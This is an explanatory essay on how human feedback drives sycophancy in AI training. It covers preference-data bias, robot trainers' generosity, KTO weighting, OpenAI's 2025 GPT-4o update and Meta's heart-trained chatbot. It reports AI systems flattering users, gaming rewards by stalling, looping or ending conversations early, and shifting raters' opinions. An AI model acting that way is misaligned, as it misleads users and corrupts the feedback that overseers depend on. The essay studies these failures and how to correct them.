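Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average increase was only 0.3 points, and most of the sycophancy was present before preference training.

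This is good evidence against the claim that preference training creates most sycophancy, at least in small open models. Human labels may still be partly responsible. Much of the data for supervised fine-tuning came from larger AI systems that had already gone through preference training, and Yang and colleagues note that these systems could have passed on sycophancy that came from their raters. They also found that in all three models' preference data, the chosen responses activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy more strongly than the rejected ones did.

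The findings conflict less than the paper titles suggest. Sharma and colleagues never claimed that labels were the only cause of sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues found that preference models favored agreement on some prompts and correction on more of them, so preference training could increase sycophancy on one test and reduce it on another, which is roughly the pattern in the table. A developer who gives more weight to raters' short-term reactions could still get a much worse result, as OpenAI's account of its 2025 GPT-4o update suggests.

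Labels can cause sycophancy even when raters have no bias towards agreement. Suppose users are right in 80% of the prompts in a dataset, and raters choose the agreeing response 73% of the time when the user is right and 27% of the time when the user is wrong. The agreeing response then wins 64% of the time overall. A preference model that can't distinguish correct users from mistaken ones learns a bonus of about 0.57 for agreeing, and applies it to false claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of this kind of overgeneralization. Better raters wouldn't fix it, but more examples of mistaken users, or a preference model with more factual knowledge, would help.

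Unwarranted agreement also has causes that involve no human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against AI judges whose instructions emphasized either values such as supportiveness and social harmony or the opposite values. The model agreed without warrant on 39.9% of test prompts after training with the first set of instructions, and on 36.9% after training with the second. The researchers had picked values that seemed likely to have this effect, so the gap is weak evidence about typical AI judges. In a separate test of 14 finished models, adding a short profile of the user just before the question raised unwarranted agreement by 7 points on average, without further training.

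The evidence suggests that human labels play a modest role in sycophancy. Raters slightly favour responses that agree with the user, sometimes with good reason, and training can amplify this preference. But correcting only the preference data would probably leave most of the sycophancy in place.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

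$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing responses and $m_0$ the average over correcting ones. The paper proves that, of all the ways to meet this condition, the penalty changes the result of ordinary training the least.

In the example with weak training, $m_1$ is 1.65 and $m_0$ is 1.41, so the penalty is 0.16, which lowers the score for agreement from 0.5 to 0.34. The trained system then agrees 40% of the time, as it did at the start. It still learns that raters prefer explanations, so explained corrections rise to 38.7% and curt ones fall to 21.3%.

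It also still agrees with a false claim 40% of the time. The formula only prevents an increase, so it would do little for models like those of Yang and colleagues, which were sycophantic before preference training. A larger penalty could reduce agreement further, but it would also override more of what raters prefer. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a system with their penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

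In principle, the penalty does not affect warranted agreement, because it applies only when the user's belief is false. But someone has to identify the false beliefs, which is easy for trivia questions with an answer key and hard for questions about a marriage or a business plan. The training process also needs a way to detect agreement, and that agreement may be implicit or selective. Shapira and colleagues warn that a system could learn during training to exploit the detector's mistakes.

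Even a fairly accurate detector of false beliefs would penalize many responses for agreeing with users who are right. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are right, and the detector is correct 90% of the time for both right and mistaken users. It flags 180 of the 200 mistaken users, but also 80 users who are right, so 31% of the penalties apply to responses that were right to agree. If a correct, agreeing response scores 0.6 and a needless objection scores 0.5, a penalty of 0.16 makes the objection score higher.

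Unwarranted pushback can do harm, for instance by leading someone to abandon a sound medical decision. A system should also change its answer when a user makes a good argument, and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training against sycophancy can damage this ability.

Developers therefore need to measure both kinds of mistake, but many tests of sycophancy measure only one. For example, the 3,298 test prompts that Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote contain no valid claims, so a system that objected to everything would get a perfect score.

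## Thumbs-up feedback, from robot trainers to the GPT-4o update of 2025

The three datasets that show a pull towards agreement all record choices between responses, which cancel out any generosity a rater shows towards every response. Most chatbot users instead rate a single response with a thumb or a heart, so their generosity stays in the label. Researchers met this problem long before ChatGPT, when they let people train robots by approving or disapproving of individual actions.

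### Teaching a robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a kitchen and pick up, put down or use objects. The trainers watched and used the mouse to send her messages from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), but couldn't tell her what to do. The learning algorithm treated each message as a reward.

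On average, 69.8% of a trainer's messages were positive. Sophie's improvement can't fully explain this, because most trainers already gave more positive than negative feedback in the first quarter of the session, well before she was behaving correctly.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest two reasons. Trainers may have wanted to encourage the robot, and several said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on negative messages because Sophie didn't visibly react to them. If so, some trainers showed disapproval by staying silent, and the share of positive messages overstates how much they approved.

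Some of the positive messages were hints rather than approval. Fifteen of the 18 trainers rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, which makes sense only as a hint to pick it up next. The algorithm counted these hints as rewards for what Sophie had already done.

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found an even more consistent bias toward reward among 46 people who had trained programs to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris programs never learned to clear ten lines a game, yet their trainers gave them more reward than punishment.

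### When standing still pays better than finishing

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually optimise for the total reward over all the steps of a task. Suppose each step towards the goal deserves a reward of 1 and standing still deserves 0, but a generous trainer adds 0.5 to every reward.

| What the robot does | Deserved reward | Trainer's bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in 3 steps | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
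| Stands still for 10 steps | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The robot does better by standing still. If the two courses of action take $n_A$ and $n_B$ steps and the trainer's offset is $o$, the offset changes the gap between their totals by $(n_A - n_B)\,o$, so it cancels only if they take the same number of steps. In this example, any offset above 3/7, or about 0.43, makes ten idle steps score higher than finishing. If the robot can stand still forever, any positive offset will eventually make standing still score higher.

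Knox and Stone call this the "positive circuits" problem, because the robot can also collect approval by going round in a loop. How severe the problem is depends on the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1. The robot multiplies the value of a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0$ it cares only about the next reward, and at $\gamma = 1$ it values all future rewards equally. In the example, standing still forever is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ and finishing is worth $1.5\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2)$, so standing still is worth more once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.87.

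To test this, Knox and Stone had online workers train a robot to walk to water in a small maze, using five different discount factors. The robots reached the water less often as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 reward models the robots learned from their trainers, 35 contained at least one loop with a positive total reward. A robot that valued all future rewards equally would have walked around such a loop forever.

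The trainers partly adapted. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than reward. One trainer in another group said that the robot barely responded to the reward key and only the punishment key worked. How generously people give feedback therefore depends somewhat on how the system responds to it.

One solution is to train the robot to maximize only its immediate reward, as Google DeepMind's approval-based method, MONA, does with its systems. The robot then has nothing to gain from loops, but the trainer has to approve of each move because the robot never learns what the moves are for. Knox and Stone found they could instead send the robot back to the start each time it reached the goal and let it continue. In the example, both robots would then each get a bonus of 5 over ten steps, but the one that keeps walking to the goal would collect 15 in total, while the idle one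 would collect 5.

With this change, robots with a discount factor of 0.99 did at least as well as the short-sighted ones and seemed to learn more about the goal. When the researchers blocked the usual path, 9 of the 19 successfully trained robots in this group found another way to the water, compared with none of those with a discount factor of 0 or 0.7. But the trainers' generosity caused problems again when the robot could only plan a short way ahead from where it stood. The robot kept returning to places it had already visited, because those had collected approval while unexplored places still had a value of zero.

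Developers usually train chatbots on one response at a time, so stalling doesn't earn a chatbot the same bonus twice. Rewarding the total number of thumbs-ups in a conversation would restore the incentive to stall, because longer conversations allow more of them.

### Training directly on yes-or-no labels

Standard Bradley–Terry training needs pairs of responses, which thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't provide. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a language model directly on single responses that people approved or rejected. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

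For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$g = \log\frac{\text{probability that the system gives } y \text{ now}}{\text{probability that it gave } y \text{ before training}}.$$

A response that has become more likely has a positive $g$. The training procedure computes a penalty for each labelled response:

$$\text{approved: } \lambda_+\big[1-\sigma(\beta(g - z_0))\big], \qquad \text{rejected: } \lambda_-\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - g))\big].$$

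Here $z_0$ is the reference point, $\beta$ controls how quickly the penalty levels off, and $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ are the weights on approvals and rejections. Suppose a response has become twice as likely, so that $g$ is 0.69, and take $z_0 = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, with both weights at 1. The penalty is 0.38 if the user approved of the response and 0.62 if the user rejected it. Training therefore makes approved responses more likely and rejected ones less likely.

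The reference point $z_0$ is the average of $g$ over the responses that the system currently gives, and it measures how far training has moved the system overall. Computing it exactly is slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the response to a different prompt. If training raises $g$ indiscriminately, $z_0$ rises too and the penalty on approved responses doesn't fall, so the system has to learn what sets those responses apart.

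$z_0$ comes entirely from the system's own probabilities and uses no labels, so it doesn't adjust for how generous the users are.

The overall share of approvals enters through the weights. Suppose a share $p$ of the users who labelled a response approved of it. Making the response more likely lowers the penalty on the approvals and raises it on the rejections. Because $\sigma$ is symmetric, the net effect is to push the response up whenever

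$$\lambda_+\,p > \lambda_-\,(1-p), \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda_-}{\lambda_+ + \lambda_-}.$$

If thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs have equal weight, training pushes up any response that more than half of users approve of. When 80% of all labels are thumbs-ups, that includes many responses that are worse than average. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the labels so that the total weight on thumbs-ups is between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight on thumbs-downs. With 800 thumbs-ups and 200 thumbs-downs, a ratio of 1 makes each thumbs-down count four times as much as a thumbs-up. Training then pushes up only responses with an approval rate above 80%, which is the overall average. At a ratio of 1.5, the threshold is 73%.

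Well-chosen weights can therefore correct for an approval bias that all users share. If the bias raised the approval rate of every response from 70% to 80%, the break-even point would rise too. The weights can't correct for differences between users, because a thumbs-up counts the same whether it comes from someone who approves of everything or someone who rarely approves.

KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization in language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though it learned from single labels rather than pairs. It also did well with up to 90% of the approved examples removed and the weights adjusted. *MR-Align* (2025), which trains reasoning models to be more factual, uses the same method and calls it robust to imbalanced labels. But Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the examples at random. Users don't decide at random whether to click, so the experiment provides little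 evidence about how well KTO handles the gaps in real feedback.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

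OpenAI explained the episode in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the responses. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with changes to the model's use of memory and fresher data.

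Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also believes that the users' feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favors agreeable responses.

A small calculation shows how harmless changes can combine into a harmful one. (OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so these numbers are invented.) Suppose the primary signal scores an honest response 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering response 0.6 higher. If a developer gives one new signal a quarter of the total weight, the honest response still leads:

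$$0.75 \times 0.4 - 0.25 \times 0.6 = +0.15.$$

With both new signals at a quarter each, the flattering response wins:

$$0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = -0.10.$$

A developer who tested the new signals one at a time would have approved both.

OpenAI tested the combined update before releasing it. The results generally looked good, both in its standard evaluations and in A/B tests, which give the old and new versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the tests OpenAI required before a release did not include one for it. OpenAI released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it, and later called that decision wrong.

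The A/B tests were a weak check because they measured thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A system that had learned to win thumbs-ups was bound to look good on part of the test. Only the expert testers noticed a problem, probably because their judgement didn't depend on the same ratings.

OpenAI promised to make behavior problems such as deception and poor reliability a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models early, and weight long-term satisfaction heavily when it used feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks any use of thumbs-up data is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

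OpenAI described its account as an early assessment, and neither post reports a training run without the thumbs signal. A model trained partly on users' clicks became very sycophantic, but the case doesn't show how much of the change came from the clicks.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test at Meta. The researchers used people's heart reactions to messages from Meta's chatbot to train a model that predicts whether a response will get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had alongside helpfulness and safety.

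| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The most heavily trained one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. In the training data, messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, since people often leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. Meta's chatbot rushed towards the end of the conversation because users gave more approval there, whereas the robots in Knox and Stone's maze avoided the goal because reaching it stopped the approval.

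Only about 0.1% of messages got a heart, and all the others had the label 0 in the training data. A response that satisfied a user but got no heart therefore had the same label as one that annoyed someone. The model also tended to penalize justified refusals, which people rarely give a heart, and was poor at telling factual responses from false ones.

A later report from Meta describes a more cautious approach. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, cover the AI characters that Meta ran on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between July 2024 and April 2025. They experimented with models that predict thumbs-ups and decided against using them directly in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

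- Users often ignore a useful clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model learns to favor long answers over questions.
- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels varies between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images, so the model can predict clicks by recognising the topic instead of judging the response.
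- The model pays too much attention to how happy the user already seemed earlier in the conversation.

Nie and colleagues still used the predictions, but only to help rank candidate responses when picking examples for the system to imitate. Their main training signal was trained raters' choices between responses. That signal could also be misleading. One version of the system beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a preference model trained on user conversations, yet users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%.

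### Generous users

Three things could inflate thumbs-up feedback, and each needs its own correction: some users approve of nearly everything, users may approve of flattery in particular, and the people who click may differ from those who don't.

Users who rate everything generously can't explain why the GPT-4o update did well in A/B tests. Both groups contain similar users, so the generous ones raise the scores of the old and new versions equally. Their generosity can still distort training when it correlates with a feature of the responses. Nie and colleagues found that chat models strongly copy the style of earlier messages, so a cheerful user who writes with emojis may well get more emojis back.

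Suppose Eva approves of 90% of the responses she rates and Farid approves of 40%, and neither cares about emojis. Eva rates 80 responses with emojis and 20 without, while Farid rates 20 with and 80 without. Pooling their labels gives

$$\text{with emojis: } \frac{72+8}{100} = 80\%, \qquad \text{without: } \frac{18+32}{100} = 50\%.$$

A preference model that doesn't distinguish between users will learn that people like emojis. Subtracting each user's own approval rate from their labels, as a per-user baseline, corrects this and removes the 30-point gap.

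The baseline is hard to estimate for people who seldom click. If a user's true approval rate is 70%, the rate observed over five ratings has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Subtracting the baseline can also remove real information, since a user may approve often because the system handles their questions well. Like a comparison, the subtraction does not remove any shared taste for flattery from the labels.

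### Users who like flattery

A preference for flattery among users does fit the GPT-4o test results, since it would favor the new version over the old one. OpenAI gave this kind of explanation, and it is consistent with the bias towards agreement in the preference datasets. If this explanation is right, the clicks accurately record what users liked at the time, so adjusting for who clicked won't remove the bias, and the developer needs a separate signal that doesn't reward flattery.

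Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, letting hearts influence training only among responses that already score well on helpfulness. At present they add the scores, so a large gain in hearts can make up for a loss of helpfulness. A minimum helpfulness score would prevent this. The model could still say goodbye when the user is leaving, but a goodbye in the middle of a conversation would fall below the minimum.

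This kind of check works only if it doesn't share the bias. A helpfulness model trained on paid raters' choices may itself lean slightly towards agreement, so when a claim has a known answer, it is better to compare the response with that answer. Developers can also test whether users who are wrong give a thumbs-up to responses that agree with them as often as users who are right do.

### Users who don't click

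The people who click may be unusual, or they may click only at unusual moments. The two problems look alike in the data but need different corrections.

Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 effusive responses in conversations about feelings and another 10,000 to factual questions. Users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 2% of the first group and 0.2% of the second. Of the 200 ratings in the emotional conversations, 90% are thumbs-ups, compared with 30% of the 20 ratings on factual answers. The pooled approval rate is 85%, because nearly all the ratings come from the emotional conversations. Survey researchers correct for uneven response rates by weighting each response by one over the chance of getting it. Here, a rating on a factual answer would count ten times as much as one in an emotional conversation, and the approval rate would fall to 60%. The new figure is less precise, with a standard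 error of about 5 points, because half the weight rests on 20 ratings.

Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who click feel the same as those who don't. Meta's goodbyes suggest otherwise. The chance that a response gets a heart is

$$P(\text{heart}) = P(\text{pleased}) \times P(\text{clicks, if pleased}),$$

if only pleased users leave hearts. Suppose an ordinary answer pleases 80% of users, of whom 1 in 1,000 leave a heart, while a cheerful goodbye pleases only 60%, of whom 3 in 1,000 do. The goodbye gets more than twice as many hearts (0.18% against 0.08%) although fewer people liked it. Weighting by type of user won't help, because the response itself changes how likely a pleased user is to click.

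A developer would do better to pick responses at random and ask the user to rate each one, whether or not the user was about to click. About 1,300 answers for each version of a system would usually be enough to detect a drop in approval from 70% to 65%, a small number for a product with 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. Some users would ignore the request, but the developer would know how many and could ask some of them again.

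## When the system being rated influences its raters

Asking randomly chosen users for ratings addresses the bias that arises when users choose whether to rate, but those users still judge text that the system wrote. The system's leanings, such as a political view, can therefore get into the labels. Raters may attribute a response's quality to the view it expresses, or the response may persuade them of that view. Raters who already hold the view may approve of a response because it agrees with them.

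### Credit for quality

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about energy, and its responses that favor nuclear power are better on average than those that oppose it, perhaps because it learned from better-written arguments for that side. The raters have no opinion on nuclear power and reward only quality. Let $v$ be 1 for a response that favors nuclear power and 0 for one that opposes it. A rater's score is

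$$s = q + \gamma v + e,$$

where $q$ is quality, $\gamma$ is the raters' taste for the view (zero in this case) and $e$ is noise. A preference model that could detect only the view would compare the average scores of the two groups and find a gap of

$$b = \gamma + (\bar q_1 - \bar q_0) = \gamma + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the gap in average quality. Statisticians call the extra $\delta$ *omitted-variable bias*. The model leaves out quality, so the view gets the credit for it.

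Real preference models do detect quality, but imperfectly. Suppose the model gets a noisy reading $m$ of each response's quality, and let $\lambda$ be the share of the variation in these readings, among responses on the same side, that reflects real differences in quality. The best estimate of a response's quality starts from the average for its side and moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the reading:

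$$\hat q = \bar q_v + \lambda\,(m - \bar q_v).$$

Two responses with the same reading but opposite views then get estimates that differ by $(1-\lambda)\,\delta$, which is the bonus for the view.

Suppose the pro-nuclear responses average 6.5, the anti-nuclear ones average 5.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. If one response from each side gets a reading of 6, the model estimates 6.5 + 0.6 × (6 − 6.5) = 6.2 for the pro-nuclear response and 5.5 + 0.6 × (6 − 5.5) = 5.8 for the anti-nuclear one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this 0.4 bonus gives the pro-nuclear response a 60% chance of beating an equally good anti-nuclear response.

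These estimates are fine as predictions about the chatbot's original responses, because the pro-nuclear ones really were better. They go wrong during training, when the chatbot can get the bonus by favoring nuclear power more often without writing any better. More labels wouldn't help, because $\delta$ is a real difference between the responses. Hahm and colleagues found that training can strengthen a bias that raters never favored.

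### Changing raters' minds

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an autocomplete assistant, based on the language model GPT-3, that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Afterwards, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favorable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Even when the assistant contradicted people's own views, only 30% of them noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

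A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), found the same pattern in 2,582 people writing about topics such as standardized testing and the death penalty. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that opinions in the first experiment moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and that the shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggestions. Warning people about the bias made no difference, so a warning in the labelling instructions probably wouldn't protect raters. The same arguments had less effect when presented as a plain list, and raters usually read responses rather than write with the system's help, so they are probably less exposed than these participants were.

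Conversation can have a larger effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash prizes. On a 0–100 scale of agreement, the debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more. The AI still had an advantage after the debaters had practised against it, but lost it when the researchers made it write at human speed and length. The advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims that an AI can fit into a conversation.

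Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up (correlation 0.05). This is a problem for labelling, because a rater reading a long response full of claims has the same difficulty detecting inaccuracy.

These systems were instructed to persuade, unlike a system in ordinary preference training. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that models told to argue one side of a policy issue moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points compared with models left to converse naturally. They detected no effect from the models left to converse naturally, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out any effect they had defined in advance as meaningful. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden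 Persuaders*, found that the Democratic nominee's lead among 935 American voters grew from 0.7% to 4.6% after conversations with models that nobody had asked to persuade. Both results could be right, because the first experiment measured opinions on policy and the second measured choice of candidate.

Training can also make a system more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which covers 19 models and 76,977 participants, reports that training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Preference training could have a similar effect if raters approve of whatever convinces them.

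The largest test of covert influence found very little effect. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 people used as an everyday assistant. For eight weeks, one version covertly argued against each user's earlier opinion of universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 in another group that had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

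The covert version had few opportunities to influence its users, 40% of whom never saw a mention of basic income. Raters don't have this protection, because the developer chooses the prompts. A smaller test on the same platform is closer to labelling work. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some a favorable picture and others a balanced one. The favorable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

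*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) found that people moved towards the model's side whatever party they supported. A shared lean in the responses would therefore push most raters the same way, so its effect on the labels would cancel out less than if some raters moved left and others right.

### Raters who share the system's values

Raters also bring views of their own. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans responses from 24 language models to 30 political questions and asked which way the responses leaned. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning, as Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. Democrats mostly saw this slant too, so the perception can't come only from disagreement with the responses, but Republicans saw a stronger slant, which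 suggests that disagreement adds to it. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the responses less biased and rated them higher in quality.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured the match between rater and response more directly. Each of their 7,434 American participants gave their position on four issues, such as abortion or gun control, and then rated one AI response on each. The researchers converted agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response" into a score from 0 to 1.

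| Response | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4 without special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Raters who agreed with a one-sided response scored it about 0.27 higher than raters who disagreed with it. The balanced response scored only about 0.06 lower than a response on the rater's own side. When raters judged whether a response was fair, that gap was at most about 0.02, so asking about fairness gives a system less incentive to take the rater's side.

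With this much value match, the make-up of the rater pool affects the labels. Six in ten participants in Jakesch and colleagues' study, recruited online through Prolific, leaned liberal. If 60% of raters took the liberal side on each issue, liberal responses would average 0.64, conservative ones 0.58 and balanced ones 0.69. A preference model trained only on one-sided responses would learn a liberal lean. If its training data also included balanced responses, it would learn to score those highest, and liberal responses would overtake them only if more than 78% of the pool were liberal.

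The same figures can be used to estimate how much persuasion could add. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, one overt conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. If 21 of every 100 raters switched to the liberal side and then approved of liberal responses as much as others on that side do, average approval of those responses would rise by 0.21 × (0.75 − 0.47), or about 0.06. That is much less than the 0.28 gap between raters who agree and raters who disagree. For a typical labelling project, who the raters are probably matters more than whether the system changes their minds.

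### Feedback that depends on past behavior

A system can influence its ratings without expressing any values, because people judge it against what they have come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without crossing green ones. Workers learned that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a long detour, and a good dog took the shortest safe path.

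Each dog behaved as expected for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback, given on a scale from −50 to 50, for its first step.

The researchers suggest that trainers reward improvement. In their formula, feedback on an action equals the action's value minus the value of what the learner would normally do. Suppose the shortest path is worth 10, the detour 6, and the walk through the green squares 0.

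| Earlier behavior | Predicted feedback on the detour | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 6 − 0 = +6 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 6 − 6 = 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | 6 − 10 = −4 | −10.8 |

The same step earned praise from one group and punishment from the others. The formula correctly predicts whether feedback is positive or negative for the bad and good dogs. It predicts no feedback for an alright dog that repeats its usual detour, but trainers punished that dog. They may have judged it against the target as well as its past behavior, or punished it for failing to improve.

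If chatbot users behave like this, a thumbs-up partly means "better than usual". Suppose users give a thumbs-up to anything above the quality they are used to. A response of quality 6 gets one when the chatbot's usual quality is 5, but not after an update raises it to 7. A developer who pools ratings from before and after the update would mistake a change in expectations for a change in quality. When a rater chooses between two responses, the same expectation applies to both and cancels, much like a rater offset. Developers who need single ratings could include the same older responses in every round of rating and check whether their scores drift.

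### Choosing candidates and recording views

To keep a view from being rewarded for the quality of the responses that express it, a developer has to make the view and quality uncorrelated in the candidate responses. Taking candidates from several systems helps if the systems have different leanings and similar skill. Otherwise it can create a new correlation. Suppose a strong system writes responses of quality 7 and expresses a certain view in 80% of them, while a weak system writes responses of quality 5 and expresses it in 20%. If they supply equal numbers, responses with the view average 6.6 and the rest average 5.4, even though each system writes equally well whether or not it expresses the view.

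Having each system write on every side is safer. Stray and colleagues collected ordinary responses from five models and also told GPT 5.4 to argue for each side and to write a balanced version. Conservatives approved of GPT 5.4's conservative responses almost exactly as much as liberals approved of its liberal ones (0.74 and 0.75), which suggests the two sets were about equally good. A developer can go further and edit a response so that only the view changes.

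The Community Alignment dataset also used deliberately varied candidates, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that in most of its pairs, both candidates agreed with the user to the same degree. Varying the candidates' values evidently doesn't guarantee that they differ in other features that can bias a label, so a developer should check each feature of interest separately.

Hiding the source is easy, and it stops raters from rewarding or punishing a response because of the company behind it. Stray and colleagues hid the source. Westwood and colleagues did too, and their participants compared anonymized responses head to head, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). But raters still see the views in the text and can be persuaded by its arguments.

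To detect persuasion, a developer needs to know what raters thought before they read the responses. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask participants for their opinions beforehand, because people who have just stated an opinion may feel committed to it. Afterwards, they asked participants what they had believed before the task, but the assistant had influenced those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. The follow-up's second experiment solved both problems by recording opinions weeks before the writing task.

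Opinions can also change for unrelated reasons, so some raters should work on other topics as a comparison group. If support for a policy rises from 50% to 58% among people who rated responses about it, and from 50% to 52% in the comparison group, the responses account for about 6 points of the increase.

For a single judgement, the rater can record an answer before seeing the system's. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first decided whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer in 33% of the trials where the AI disagreed and in 0.3% of those where it agreed. The AI still influenced people who had answered first, but the researchers had their judgements from before that influence.

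Developers can also use raters' earlier opinions to address value match, by calculating approval separately for each side of an issue instead of averaging over whoever signed up. Stray and colleagues propose finding the responses for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, then choosing the one with the smallest gap in approval. The balanced response met this standard on 60% of their 20 issues. The method suits disputes about values better than disputes about facts, because a false statement could win equal approval from both sides.

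### Which preference counts

If the records show that a system changed its raters' preferences, the developer must decide whether to train on the preferences from before or after the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) formalizes this problem. The usual mathematical model of an AI system's decisions scores every outcome with one fixed reward function. The paper replaces that function with a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ represents the person's current preferences, which the system's actions can change. The same event can then get different scores under different values of $\theta$.

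For example, a reader enjoys careful news analysis, but a steady diet of outrage would change the reader's taste.

| What the system shows | Score by original taste | Score by final taste |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis (taste stays the same) | 7 | 7 |
| Outrage (taste changes) | 3 | 9 |
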